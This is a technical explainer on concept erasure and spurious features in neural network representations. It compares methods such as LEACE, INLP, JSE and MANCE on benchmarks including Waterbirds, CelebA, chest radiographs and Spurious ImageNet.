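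The theorem concerns loss, not accuracy, and a feature that doesn't lower the loss can still predict the class accurately. Suppose a feature equals $-1$ in 90% of class A and $+9$ in the rest, while class B is the mirror image. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the feature, yet its sign identifies the class 90% of the time. "No linear classifier can read the attribute" therefore means that no linear classifier trained in the usual way can read it.

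A linear edit erases an attribute if and only if it removes every direction along which the class means differ. The attribute rank is the number of independent directions among these differences. Two means lie on a line and three lie in a plane, so the rank is at most 1 for two classes, 2 for three, and $K - 1$ for $K$.

Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least in mean squared distance. For a binary attribute and a representation with overall mean $\mu$, its formula reduces to

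$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \delta.$$

The fraction is a linear classifier's estimate of how much of the attribute is in $x$, and LEACE subtracts that fraction of $\delta$ from $x$. INLP uses the same kind of classifier but subtracts along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so it has to repeat the step.

### Two labels, one direction

Rank 1 for a binary attribute therefore follows from having two labels, not from anything particular to neural networks. Even if the background affected 2,000 independent properties of a representation, the difference between the land mean and the water mean would be a single vector.

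The limit on the number of directions depends on how many distinctions someone has labelled. The Waterbirds backgrounds show four kinds of scene, two of water and two of land. With the usual land and water labels, the attribute rank is at most 1. With a label for each kind of scene, it could be 3. Sorting the same pictures into 100 finer types would raise the limit to 99 without changing the pictures or the network. Similarly, erasing 20 binary attributes takes at most 20 directions.

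A measured rank can still be informative if it is far below the limit. If a network could distinguish 100 types of scene but their means lay close to a three-dimensional subspace, the low rank would reflect how the network represents scenes and would support the low-dimensional view. The binary attributes in the standard benchmarks can't provide such evidence, because their rank is 1 whenever a linear classifier can predict the attribute at all.

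### When the bird and the background go together

Even a single direction is hard to interpret if the attribute is correlated with the label. Suppose a representation equals $yc + as$ plus noise, where $y = \pm 1$ is the bird, $a = \pm 1$ is the background, and $c$ and $s$ are perpendicular vectors of equal length. If both types of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird in a share $q$ of images, half the difference between the two background means is

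$$s + (2q - 1)\,c.$$

With $q = 0.9$ this is $s + 0.8c$, so the "background direction" encodes the bird almost as strongly as the background. Removing it leaves the direction $c - 0.8s$, in which the background counts against the bird that usually goes with it. The remaining signal is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ for a bird on its usual background and $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$ for a bird on the other one. A classifier that relies on this direction should do badly on the common images.

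Holstege, Wouters and colleagues found this in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023), three years before their work on whitening. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the backgrounds match the bird, erased the background from the network's representation, and fitted a new last layer to the same biased data. Each entry in the table is the accuracy on whichever of the two types of bird was classified less accurately.

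| Method | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, nothing erased | 92.0% | 72.9% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 89.8% |
| R-LACE | 57.4% | 92.9% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 91.1% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 88.8% | 89.6% |

When the training backgrounds were random, all five methods had a worst-group accuracy of 87% to 88%, so the damage comes from the correlation. Erasing an attribute without accounting for that correlation can be worse than leaving the attribute in place.

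The last method in the table, *joint subspace estimation* (JSE), looks for background and bird directions together:

1. Fit one logistic regression for the background and another for the bird, and force their weight vectors to be perpendicular.
2. Remove the bird direction and fit both again. Continue until no significant bird direction remains.
3. Test the background direction found at that point. If it passes, add it to the spurious subspace, remove it from the original representation, and return to step 1.
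4. Stop when a background direction fails.

To pass, a direction must predict the background better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the bird. The second requirement is new and stops the method from removing directions that are mainly about birds. Both tests weight the four groups equally, because only the rare mismatched images can distinguish background directions from bird directions.

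In a synthetic dataset with 20 dimensions, including one core and one spurious feature that were correlated, JSE found one spurious direction and kept the core feature, while INLP removed both features. The formula for INLP's number of steps predicts this, because the correlation gives the data two different variances in the plane of these features. More data made INLP worse, because it could then detect the core feature's weaker association with the attribute.

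For the real datasets, Holstege and colleagues report the accuracy of JSE but not the number of directions it removed. That number would be hard to interpret because JSE, like INLP, removes directions defined by classifier weights rather than by mean differences, and because a larger sample makes weaker directions statistically significant. They report that R-LACE found rank 1 in every case, but every attribute they used was binary.

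JSE also assumes that core and spurious directions are perpendicular. When Holstege and colleagues set the angle between them to 75° in the synthetic data, JSE performed only slightly worse. On MultiNLI, with exclamation marks as the spurious attribute, LEACE had higher worst-group accuracy than JSE at the strongest correlation (67.6% vs. 63.4%). They suspect that fine-tuning BERT makes its representations of the two concepts overlap.

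Good accuracy may not require finding the right subspace. On Waterbirds with 90% matching backgrounds, fitting the last layer with equal weight on each group gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.6%, about the same as JSE's 87.8%. With 95% matching backgrounds, it gave 86.4%, compared with 83.3% for JSE.

Another experiment suggests that the subspaces of different attributes overlap. In CelebA, gender and wearing glasses were both correlated with hair colour. Removing only the gender subspace raised worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 71.8% when the groups were defined by hair colour and glasses. The size of the gain is uncertain because the smallest of these groups had only 30 test images. If the subspaces do overlap, adding up the counts for each attribute could count some directions twice.

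### Searching for background units

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) examined which units respond to the background in three pretrained networks, instead of starting from a background classifier. They did not fine-tune the networks on Waterbirds.

An automatic tool first outlined the bird in each training image. An attribution method then estimated how much each pixel affected each unit. A unit's score was its average attribution on bird pixels minus its average on background pixels, so a high score means that the unit depends mainly on the bird. A linear classifier was then fitted to the biased training set using only the units with the highest scores.

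Darbinyan and colleagues also tried changing the units. They used a linear autoencoder, which encodes the representation and then reconstructs it, to split the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 into three parts: one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background, and one for whatever else the reconstruction needs. A penalty discouraged statistical dependence between the first two parts. They repeated images from the smaller groups in the autoencoder's training data until all four groups were equally common.

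| Features given to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 units | 60.2% |
| Top 20 principal components | 51.3% |
| 100 units with the highest scores | 67.7% |
| 300 highest-scoring directions after a random rotation | 55.8% |
| Label part of the autoencoder | 78.7% |
| Top 20 principal components of the label part | 81.7% |
| Upper bound: all units, balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

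To get the upper bound, they trained on test images, half with water backgrounds and half with land, and tested on the remaining test images. The upper bound had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across training sets, so the best autoencoder result is statistically about as good.

Selecting any number of units up to about 260 improved on the full representation, and Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that many spurious features were harming the classifier. But they fitted 2,048 weights to 4,795 images without regularization, so discarding units that were merely noisy could also have helped, and the other 1,788 units need not all have been spurious. The smaller number of units can't be the whole explanation, though, because selecting 300 directions by the same scores after a random rotation, which mixes all the units, did worse than the full representation.

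The attribute rank can be 1 even when there are many background units, as in the 100-pixel example. Counting units gives the number of large entries of $\delta$. Rotating the representation changes this number but not the attribute rank.

In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, keeping the highest-scoring units lowered worst-group accuracy, and rotating the representation first made much less difference than for the other networks. The scores also varied less between units, which suggests that most units respond to both the bird and the background. But the label part of an autoencoder improved worst-group accuracy considerably, so a linear map could separate much of the bird information. A search for background units would have found almost nothing to remove, although the representation contained background information. In the third network, RegNetY, the units were already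 fairly well separated, and the autoencoder did about as well as selecting units.

The 20 components in each of the two rows are directions that the classifier keeps, like the non-zero weights of a sparse last layer, so they don't show how many directions the background occupies. The widths of the autoencoder's three parts don't show this either, because its designer chooses them. In the original representation, the 20 directions with the largest variance gave worse results than all the units together, probably because the background accounts for much of that variance. In the label part, 20 directions were enough to come close to the upper bound.

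Balancing the groups probably accounts for much of the autoencoder's success. The encoder is linear, so a linear classifier on its output is still a linear classifier on the original units. The encoder adds information from group-balanced training, which DFR also uses. However, a classifier given all three parts of the encoding did 6 points better than one given the original units, which is odd because an invertible linear map should make no difference without a penalty. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the encoder had lost some information, which happened to include part of the background.

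### Stronger bias, lower overall rank

Another line of evidence concerns the representation as a whole. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, measured its *effective rank*,

$$\rho = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \log \bar\sigma_i,$$

where $\bar\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the matrix of representations, divided by the sum of all the singular values. If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, $\rho = \log k$. If one is much larger than all the others, $\rho$ is close to 0.

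In a small network trained on coloured digits, the effective rank of the representation fell as the share of images in which the colour matched the digit rose. The same happened with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on small photographs with artificial corruptions. The largest singular values, relative to the first, stayed about the same or grew, while the many smaller ones shrank.

The correlation alone could lower the rank, so this may not be evidence that networks store spurious information in few directions. Suppose a representation is the sum of one vector for the digit and another for the colour, with ten possible values of each. If digits and colours are independent, the averages of the 100 combinations can span 18 directions, 9 for digits and 9 for colours. If each digit always has its own colour, only ten combinations occur, and their averages span at most 9 directions. The colour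 vectors are the same in both cases and span 9 directions.

Park and colleagues also tested the relationship in the other direction by adding a loss term that rewards correlations between units, which lowers the effective rank. Networks trained with this term kept much of their accuracy on images that followed the spurious correlation but lost far more on images that broke it. On coloured digits with a 95% correlation, the error rate on training images that broke the correlation rose from 20% to 96%.

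A decoder trained to reconstruct images from an ordinary biased network's representations recovered both the digit and the colour. With the extra term, the reconstructed digits were blurred and often changed into the one that usually had that colour. Lowering the rank had therefore removed core information. This fits the idea that the digit needs more directions than the colour, but it doesn't show how many the colour needs.

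The overall rank can also be low when there is more than one spurious attribute. In a version with separate colours on the left and right of each image, the extra term made the network rely more on both colours. It lowered accuracy from 29.3% to 8.7% when only the left colour was misleading, and from 96.6% to 41.6% when only the right colour was misleading.

### Editing one weight or a few units

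The smallest count comes from *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), which changes one weight of a trained network. The method treats a spurious feature as a "fictitious" class and fits a new last layer to recognise it, keeping the rest of the network frozen. It then uses activations and gradients to find the connection that matters most for this class and least for the others. It sets that connection's weight so that the decision boundary for the fictitious class becomes perpendicular to the old one, and makes the same edit in the original network. The paper reports results competitive with or better than those of the best existing methods, without using group labels.

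It seems remarkable that one weight could be enough, but simple algebra shows that one weight can always cancel one direction in a two-class score. The background moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so choose any unit $i$ that the background affects and replace its weight with

$$w_i' = w_i - \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\delta_i}.$$

The background's average effect on the score is now exactly zero, even if $\delta$ has thousands of non-zero entries.

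The damage done by editing one weight depends on the unit it applies to. Suppose a classifier averages the 100 pixels of the earlier example, with every weight equal to 0.01. Changing one weight to $-0.99$ makes the weights sum to zero, which cancels the background. But the score now depends mostly on the noise in one pixel, and if the noise has variance 1, its standard deviation in the score rises from 0.1 to about 1. Such an edit does little damage only if some unit responds strongly to the background and carries little noise or core information. The good accuracy that Hakemi and colleagues report is some evidence that such units exist. But they fixed the number of edited weights at one before they began, so that number is not a finding.

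*NeuronTune* (2025) edits whole units. It identifies biased units by comparing each unit's activations on correctly classified and misclassified images, then suppresses the biased units and retrains the last layer with the rest of the network frozen. In its theoretical model, unit $i$ is biased if $\gamma^\top w_{\mathrm{spu},i} < 0$, where $w_{\mathrm{spu},i}$ contains the unit's weights on the spurious part of the input and $\gamma$ is a vector shared by all units. Because this test depends only on the sign of the product, a single direction in the input can make one unit biased or all of them.

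Such unit counts aren't comparable with component counts either, because a component can combine many units and many components can share a unit. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), for example, uses "neural PCA" components to find spurious features in ImageNet classifiers.

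## What information remains after those directions are removed?

After LEACE removes the one direction that a linear classifier needs to predict an attribute, a small neural network can often still predict it almost as well as before. Linear erasure gives the groups the same average representation, but they can still differ in other ways.

### Equal means and unequal variances

Suppose one coordinate of a representation has mean 0 for both backgrounds, but variance 1 for land and 9 for water. The attribute rank is 0, and logistic regression on this coordinate learns nothing about the background. But values far from zero mostly come from water pictures. If the two backgrounds are equally common, guessing water when the coordinate is more than about 1.57 from zero, and land otherwise, is right 74% of the time.

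Small differences in variance add up over many coordinates. If each coordinate has variance 1 for one background and 1.5 for the other, a single coordinate identifies the background with only 55% accuracy, but the sum of squares of 100 independent coordinates does so with about 92%. Each direction gives little information about the background, yet a projection would have to remove all 100 to make the two distributions equal.

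The limit of $K-1$ directions applies to differences between group means, not to differences in variance. Even for a binary attribute, the difference between the two groups' covariance matrices can have a rank as high as the number of dimensions in the representation. Groups with equal means and covariances can also have differently shaped distributions.

### Removing variance directions as well

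Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how well a non-linear classifier could read an attribute after each of three stages of erasure:

1. LEACE removes the direction along which the group means differ.
2. A projection removes the two directions along which the variances differ most, which are the eigenvectors of $\Delta\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value.
3. An iterative stage trains a small neural network to predict the attribute, then shrinks each representation along the direction to which that network's output is most sensitive. It uses only directions in which similar unedited representations vary. It runs for 60 rounds and trains a new network every eight.

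The third stage has no rank, because each example moves along its own directions.

Avitan and colleagues ran experiments in 119 settings. Thirty-nine of these paired each of 13 open language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) with each of three attributes: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender in the biographies, and the safety of a response. They took the representations from the middle layer of each language model. The other 80 settings used the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and paired each of 40 CelebA attributes with each of two sets of attributes that the edit was supposed to preserve.

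The table gives the accuracy of a newly trained non-linear classifier, averaged over the 13 language models.

| Attribute | Guessing the more common value | After LEACE | After removing two variance directions | After the iterative stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

The sycophancy results support the low-dimensional view. In Mistral-7B, removing two variance directions, bringing the total removed to three, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92.0% to 55.1%, which is close to guessing. For gender in the same model, removing two variance directions reduced accuracy only from 85.1% to 81.5%. Avitan and colleagues found that removing more variance directions didn't help and began to damage other information. So the remaining gender information is either spread thinly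 over many directions or not a difference in variance at all.

These accuracies are lower limits on what remains, because a classifier can miss information. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on gender was no better than guessing after LEACE, but 60.6% after the two variance directions were also removed. A projection can't add information about gender to new examples, so the first classifier must have missed some. The last column also overstates how well removal works, because it reports the round with test accuracy closest to guessing for each setting. It considers only rounds that lowered performance on a second task, such as predicting professions, by at most 5 points.

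On CelebA, the classifier beat guessing by an average of 6.4 points after LEACE and 5.1 points after the variance directions were removed, but did no better than guessing after the iterative stage. These averages are for edits that were allowed to lose up to 5 points on the five attributes least correlated with the erased one. When the edit had to preserve the five most correlated attributes to within 1 point, the full method succeeded for only 19 of the 40 attributes.

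### How many directions must a projection remove?

Early attempts at non-linear erasure protected against one kind of classifier at a time. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from GloVe word vectors using kernels, which let a linear method draw curved boundaries. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings predicted gender with 59% accuracy on average. With different settings, its accuracy was 98%. A network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97% accuracy after every version of the erasure.

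Density matching avoids this problem by trying to make the whole distributions equal. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a projection that minimizes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v),$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are projected representations from one group, $v$ and $v'$ are from the other, and $k$ measures similarity, falling from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. With the Gaussian kernels they use, this quantity is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

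The user chooses how many directions to remove. The next table shows how this choice affects the biographies, which BERT represents with 768 numbers each. LEACE removes the first direction, density matching removes the rest, and neural networks then predict gender and profession from what remains.

| Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
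| 1 (LEACE alone) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 168 | 86.3% | 76.7% |
| 368 | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| 518 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 618 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 718 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Removing one direction was enough to stop a linear classifier from recovering the information, but more than 600 had to be removed to bring a neural network's accuracy close to chance (53.5%), and accuracy on professions fell by over 14 points.

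The other two datasets had 300 dimensions each. For GloVe vectors, removing 175 directions reduced accuracy at predicting gender to 51.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. For tweets in African-American or Standard American English, a neural network still identified the dialect 57.2% of the time after the method removed 285 directions.

As with INLP, these counts are upper limits. Gradient descent may not find the best projection, and a projection must delete a direction entirely even if the groups differ only slightly along it. The iterative stage of MANCE reduced gender prediction to near chance while lowering profession accuracy by only a few points, although in different models and with a different test. But none of these results is evidence that a *small* fixed subspace contains all the information about gender.

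### Hiding an attribute overall or within each label

Linear information can remain too. Take the earlier representation $yc + as$, in which the bird $y$ and the background $a$ match in 90% of images. Removing the background direction leaves one coordinate, $y - 0.8a$, plus noise. Its average value in each group is:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.2 (45% of images) | 1.8 (5%) |
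| Landbird | −1.8 (5%) | −0.2 (45%) |

The mean over all water pictures is $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 1.8 = 0$, and the mean over all land pictures is also 0, so LEACE has succeeded. But within each type of bird, the two backgrounds still differ by 1.6. A linear classifier given the type of bird can therefore identify the background.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. For a binary label and a binary attribute, let $q$ be the share of examples with label 1. Within label $j$, let $\rho_j$ be the share of examples with the attribute, $\mu_j$ the mean representation, and $\kappa_j$ the covariance between the representation and the attribute. Then

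$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, a) = (1-q)\,\kappa_0 + q\,\kappa_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Overall erasure makes the left side zero. If the attribute is associated with the label, $\rho_1 \ne \rho_0$. If a linear classifier can still learn the label, $\mu_1 \ne \mu_0$. When both hold, the last term is nonzero, so $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ can't both be zero. An edit that hides such an attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each label must therefore also destroy the linear signal for the label.

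For spurious correlations, erasing within each label is better, because the background shouldn't change the score of a given type of bird. In the example, this would remove $s$ and keep $c$. The background would still be predictable overall, but only through its correlation with the type of bird. Erasing within each label can also mean removing more directions, because with $L$ labels and $K$ attribute values there can be up to $L(K-1)$ differences between means, which is 2 for Waterbirds instead of 1.

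He and colleagues tested both kinds of erasure on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

The table reports AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on radiographs.

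| What the classifier predicts | Before erasure | After LEACE | After within-label erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis (linear or neural network) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis (linear) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung (linear) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung (neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

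LEACE made the linear classifier for collapsed lungs worse, mainly on patients with a tube. The AUROC for distinguishing these patients from people with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For patients with a collapsed lung but no tube, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Erasing the background from Waterbirds similarly made the classifier worse on birds with their usual background.

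Within-label erasure avoided most of this damage but didn't hide the tube any better, partly because only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate the direction well. When He and colleagues fitted the erasure on the same images they tested, a linear classifier's AUROCs within the two diagnoses were 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after within-label erasure. LEACE therefore leaves some linear leakage, but on these images it is small compared with what a neural network can recover.

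The results were similar when He and colleagues studied 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the label and erasing the other. They used four frozen image encoders and tested on people who weren't in the fitting data. After LEACE, a linear classifier that wasn't given the label predicted the erased attribute with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55. When given the label, the better of a linear classifier and a neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90, retaining 91.5% to 97.3% of its advantage over chance before erasure.

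This is much more leakage than the 6.4 points Avitan and colleagues found on CelebA suggest. They trained their classifiers on only 1,200 images and measured accuracy, which may be barely better than guessing when an attribute is rare, even if the classifier ranks examples well.

Most of the CelebA pairs were weakly associated, so the conflict between the two kinds of erasure had little effect on them. For CLIP, a linear classifier given the label had an AUROC of 0.579 on average and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs. The conflict should matter more in Waterbirds, where the association is much stronger. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also found that low linear leakage overall doesn't generally mean low leakage within a class.

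Tests on the data used to fit the erasure can mislead in another way. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, considered a projection that makes two class means identical. Holding out one example moves its class mean away from it, so a nearest-mean classifier gets that example wrong. Accuracy on the fitted data therefore falls below chance, and Johansson could sometimes reconstruct the original labels by grouping dissimilar examples together. This worked even when the labels were random, so the projection itself had added the label information to the data. Fitting the projection on separate data avoids the problem.

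### Does it matter if the last layer is linear?

DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA trains a new linear layer on a frozen representation to separate two classes. Because that layer is linear, information that only a non-linear classifier can read mostly shouldn't affect its output.

Even in this setting, the erasure has to work within each label. Otherwise the background can still move the score of a waterbird from 0.2 to 1.8, as in the example above. Unequal variances can also hurt a linear classifier. Suppose the scores of waterbirds average 2 on both backgrounds, with a standard deviation of 1 on land and 3 on water, and the classifier predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. It misclassifies 2% of the waterbirds on land and 25% of those on water, so worst-group accuracy suffers even though the average scores are equal.

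The reply can fail when there are three or more classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proved that the predictions of a multiclass linear model can reveal an attribute that no linear classifier can read from the representation. This is possible because picking the largest score isn't a linear operation. In the first example in this section, the coordinate $x$ has variance 1 for land and 9 for water. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores $x$, $-x$ and 1.57. The third class has the highest score exactly when $x$ is within 1.57 of zero, so the predicted class identifies the background with 74% accuracy.

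A non-linear head can undo linear erasure with one hidden layer. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so two units can compute $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$, which add up to $|x|$. The average of $|x|$ is 0.80 for land and 2.39 for water, so the difference in variance has become a difference in means, and the attribute rank is 1 again. The same can happen when someone erases an attribute from an earlier layer of a network, because the later layers are non-linear.

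The radiographs show a similar effect in trained classifiers. After applying LEACE, He and colleagues measured how well the scores from classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs also ranked images by whether a tube was present. The AUROC was 0.569 for a linear classifier and 0.880 for a neural network. Ranking by the true diagnosis alone would give an AUROC of 0.886, so the network may have recovered signs of the disease rather than the tube. Either way, the edit hid the association only from the linear classifier.

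Further training can change the representation itself, though it doesn't always bring an erased feature back. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 independent synthetic features into four hidden units and reconstruct them. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained the output for one feature to stay near zero. That output detected the feature with an AUROC of only 0.504, but restoring a single bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.820, which shows that the network still contained information about the feature.

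When Samanta and colleagues next trained the encoder on the other 15 outputs, a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting the hidden feature from the hidden units fell from 0.867 to 0.508. A non-linear classifier based on decision trees still reached 0.718, but adding noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the hidden activations reduced this to 0.506. Some information that only a non-linear classifier can recover may therefore be too faint to matter in practice.

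That feature was independent of the others, so it only interfered with their reconstruction, and weakening it reduced the training loss. But a spurious feature helps predict the label in the training data, so strengthening it can reduce the loss. If someone erases the background from a representation and then fine-tunes the whole network on the same biased images, the earlier layers can learn to encode the background linearly again.

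## Do the small counts hold for natural images and fine-tuned language models?

The small counts hold fairly well for a single class or behaviour. In the main search, ImageNet classes with harmful spurious features have 1.4 on average, and blocking one direction in each weight matrix can remove most of an unwanted trait from a fine-tuned language model. But ImageNet as a whole has hundreds of these features, and the number of directions in language models depends on the training data and the fine-tuning method.

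Waterbirds and CelebA can't answer this question, because researchers built or chose them around one labelled attribute. A better test is data whose spurious attributes nobody specified in advance.

### Searching ImageNet for spurious features

ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 classes and no labels for spurious attributes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* describes a search of all the classes, using principal components computed separately for each one. Take class $k$ with last-layer weights $w_k$, and multiply each unit's activation by its weight:

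$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \Phi(x).$$

The entries of this vector add up to the score for the class, apart from a constant. If $v_l$ is the $l$-th principal component of $\psi_k$ over the training images of the class, $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, that component contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1} \cdot v_l)\ \big(v_l \cdot (\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k)\big)$$

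to the score. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, give the score exactly. An ordinary principal component shows only how the images vary, while these also show how much each kind of variation matters to the classifier.

The network had 2,048 components per class, too many for people to inspect, so the researchers narrowed them down:

1. They kept the 128 components with the largest variance.
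2. For each component, they started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. They used a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, because the same procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network.
3. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class most confidently.
4. A person looked at each generated image, the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l$, and heat maps of the relevant regions. The person marked the component as spurious if all of these mainly showed something other than the class object.

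The labelling took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained. Examples include bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

The researchers call a spurious feature *harmful* if it can make a network predict the class when the object is absent. To check this, they looked for photographs outside ImageNet that contained the feature without the object. The original network and three ordinary ones all classified some pictures of empty feeders as hummingbirds and some pictures of graffiti as freight cars. The networks also classified some pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 of the features and published them as a test set called Spurious ImageNet.

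### What the 322 features do and don't show

An average of 1.4 features per affected class fits the low-dimensional view, but the search was limited to ten per class and left out components with small variance. The count also depends on the criterion. An earlier search, which covered the five most important units for each class and didn't require features to be harmful, found 630 in 357 classes.

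A single attribute can also occupy two or more components. About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a feeder, which the second component picks up, and another 15% show part of a feeder, which the third picks up.

Principal components can miss an attribute because they describe variation around the class average. If every hummingbird photograph contained an identical feeder, the feeder would be part of the average $\bar\psi_k$, and no component would show it. The method is therefore best at finding features that appear in only some images of a class.

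Each $\alpha_l$ is a linear function of the same 2,048 activations (plus a constant), so 322 of them across all classes could span as many as 322 dimensions. The true number may be lower because some classes share features, such as twigs for several kinds of bird. But other features, such as the graffiti behind freight cars and eucalyptus leaves, have little to do with each other, and a classifier with 1,000 classes can respond to up to 999 directions, compared with one for Waterbirds.

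The researchers then used the components to correct the classifier. Their method, SpuFix, removes the support that the spurious components $S_k$ give to a class, without any retraining:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x), 0).$$

The score is the AUROC for distinguishing real test images of a class from its Spurious ImageNet photographs, averaged over the 100 classes. A network that ignored the spurious features should score close to 1. SpuFix raised the original network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%.

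SpuFix can be applied to another network by finding the direction in that network whose activity varies most closely with each original component. The gains were smaller there. The score rose from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5 and from 0.919 to 0.925 for a large network called EVA, with almost no change in accuracy. The features therefore come mainly from ImageNet, not from quirks of one network.

At a score of 0.763, the photograph without the object still gets the higher class probability almost a quarter of the time. Some of the remaining reliance may run through unmarked components, such as those that show parts of the same object. But a network with 57% accuracy also gives low probabilities to many real hummingbirds, and the researchers chose photographs that at least two of four networks, including this one, had misclassified, so we can't tell from the score how many directions were left.

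### Several shortcuts at once

If a dataset has several spurious attributes, removing one can make a model less accurate on some images. Li and colleagues (2023) found that suppressing one shortcut increased reliance on another, which they called the Whac-A-Mole effect. One of their datasets, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears alongside the car. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones.

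Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that the effect can appear even if the classifier gives the second shortcut no additional weight. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 85% of training images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 90%, all independently. The best classifier adds up the evidence from the features, giving a feature that is right with probability $\rho$ a weight of $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. The weights are then 1.73 for the core feature, 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the watermark.

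When only the watermark in an image is misleading, the total is $1.73 + 2.94 - 2.20$, or about 2.5, so the classifier gets the image right. Removing the background's influence reduces the total to $1.73 - 2.20$, or about $-0.5$, and the classifier gets the same image wrong. Its weight on the watermark is unchanged, but the background no longer offsets it.

In the worst case both shortcuts are misleading, and the total rises from $-3.4$ to $-0.5$, which is still an error. But Alavi proved that in this model removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it harms particular groups. Removal can stop once the core feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together.

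Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut besides the background, suppressing each shortcut by training on images in which it varied at random. Suppressing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Suppressing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after suppressing only the background, to 85.8% after suppressing only the watermark, and to 98.2% after suppressing both.

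The damage was greater with eight artificial shortcuts added to small photographs of cats and dogs. Suppressing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

This experiment also shows how easy it is to undercount shortcuts. When there are eight redundant shortcuts, changing one rarely changes the predicted class, because the other seven outweigh it. Checking for changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the score found all eight. Studies that look for one influential feature at a time may therefore report few features when a model uses many redundant ones.

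The success of last-layer retraining may not carry over either. In a version with four shortcuts, Alavi trained a network from random weights, then retrained its last layer on images with the shortcuts randomized. Worst-group accuracy was 19.0%, compared with 71.3% when the whole network was retrained. The original network had apparently not learned to tell cats from dogs well enough because so many easier features were available.

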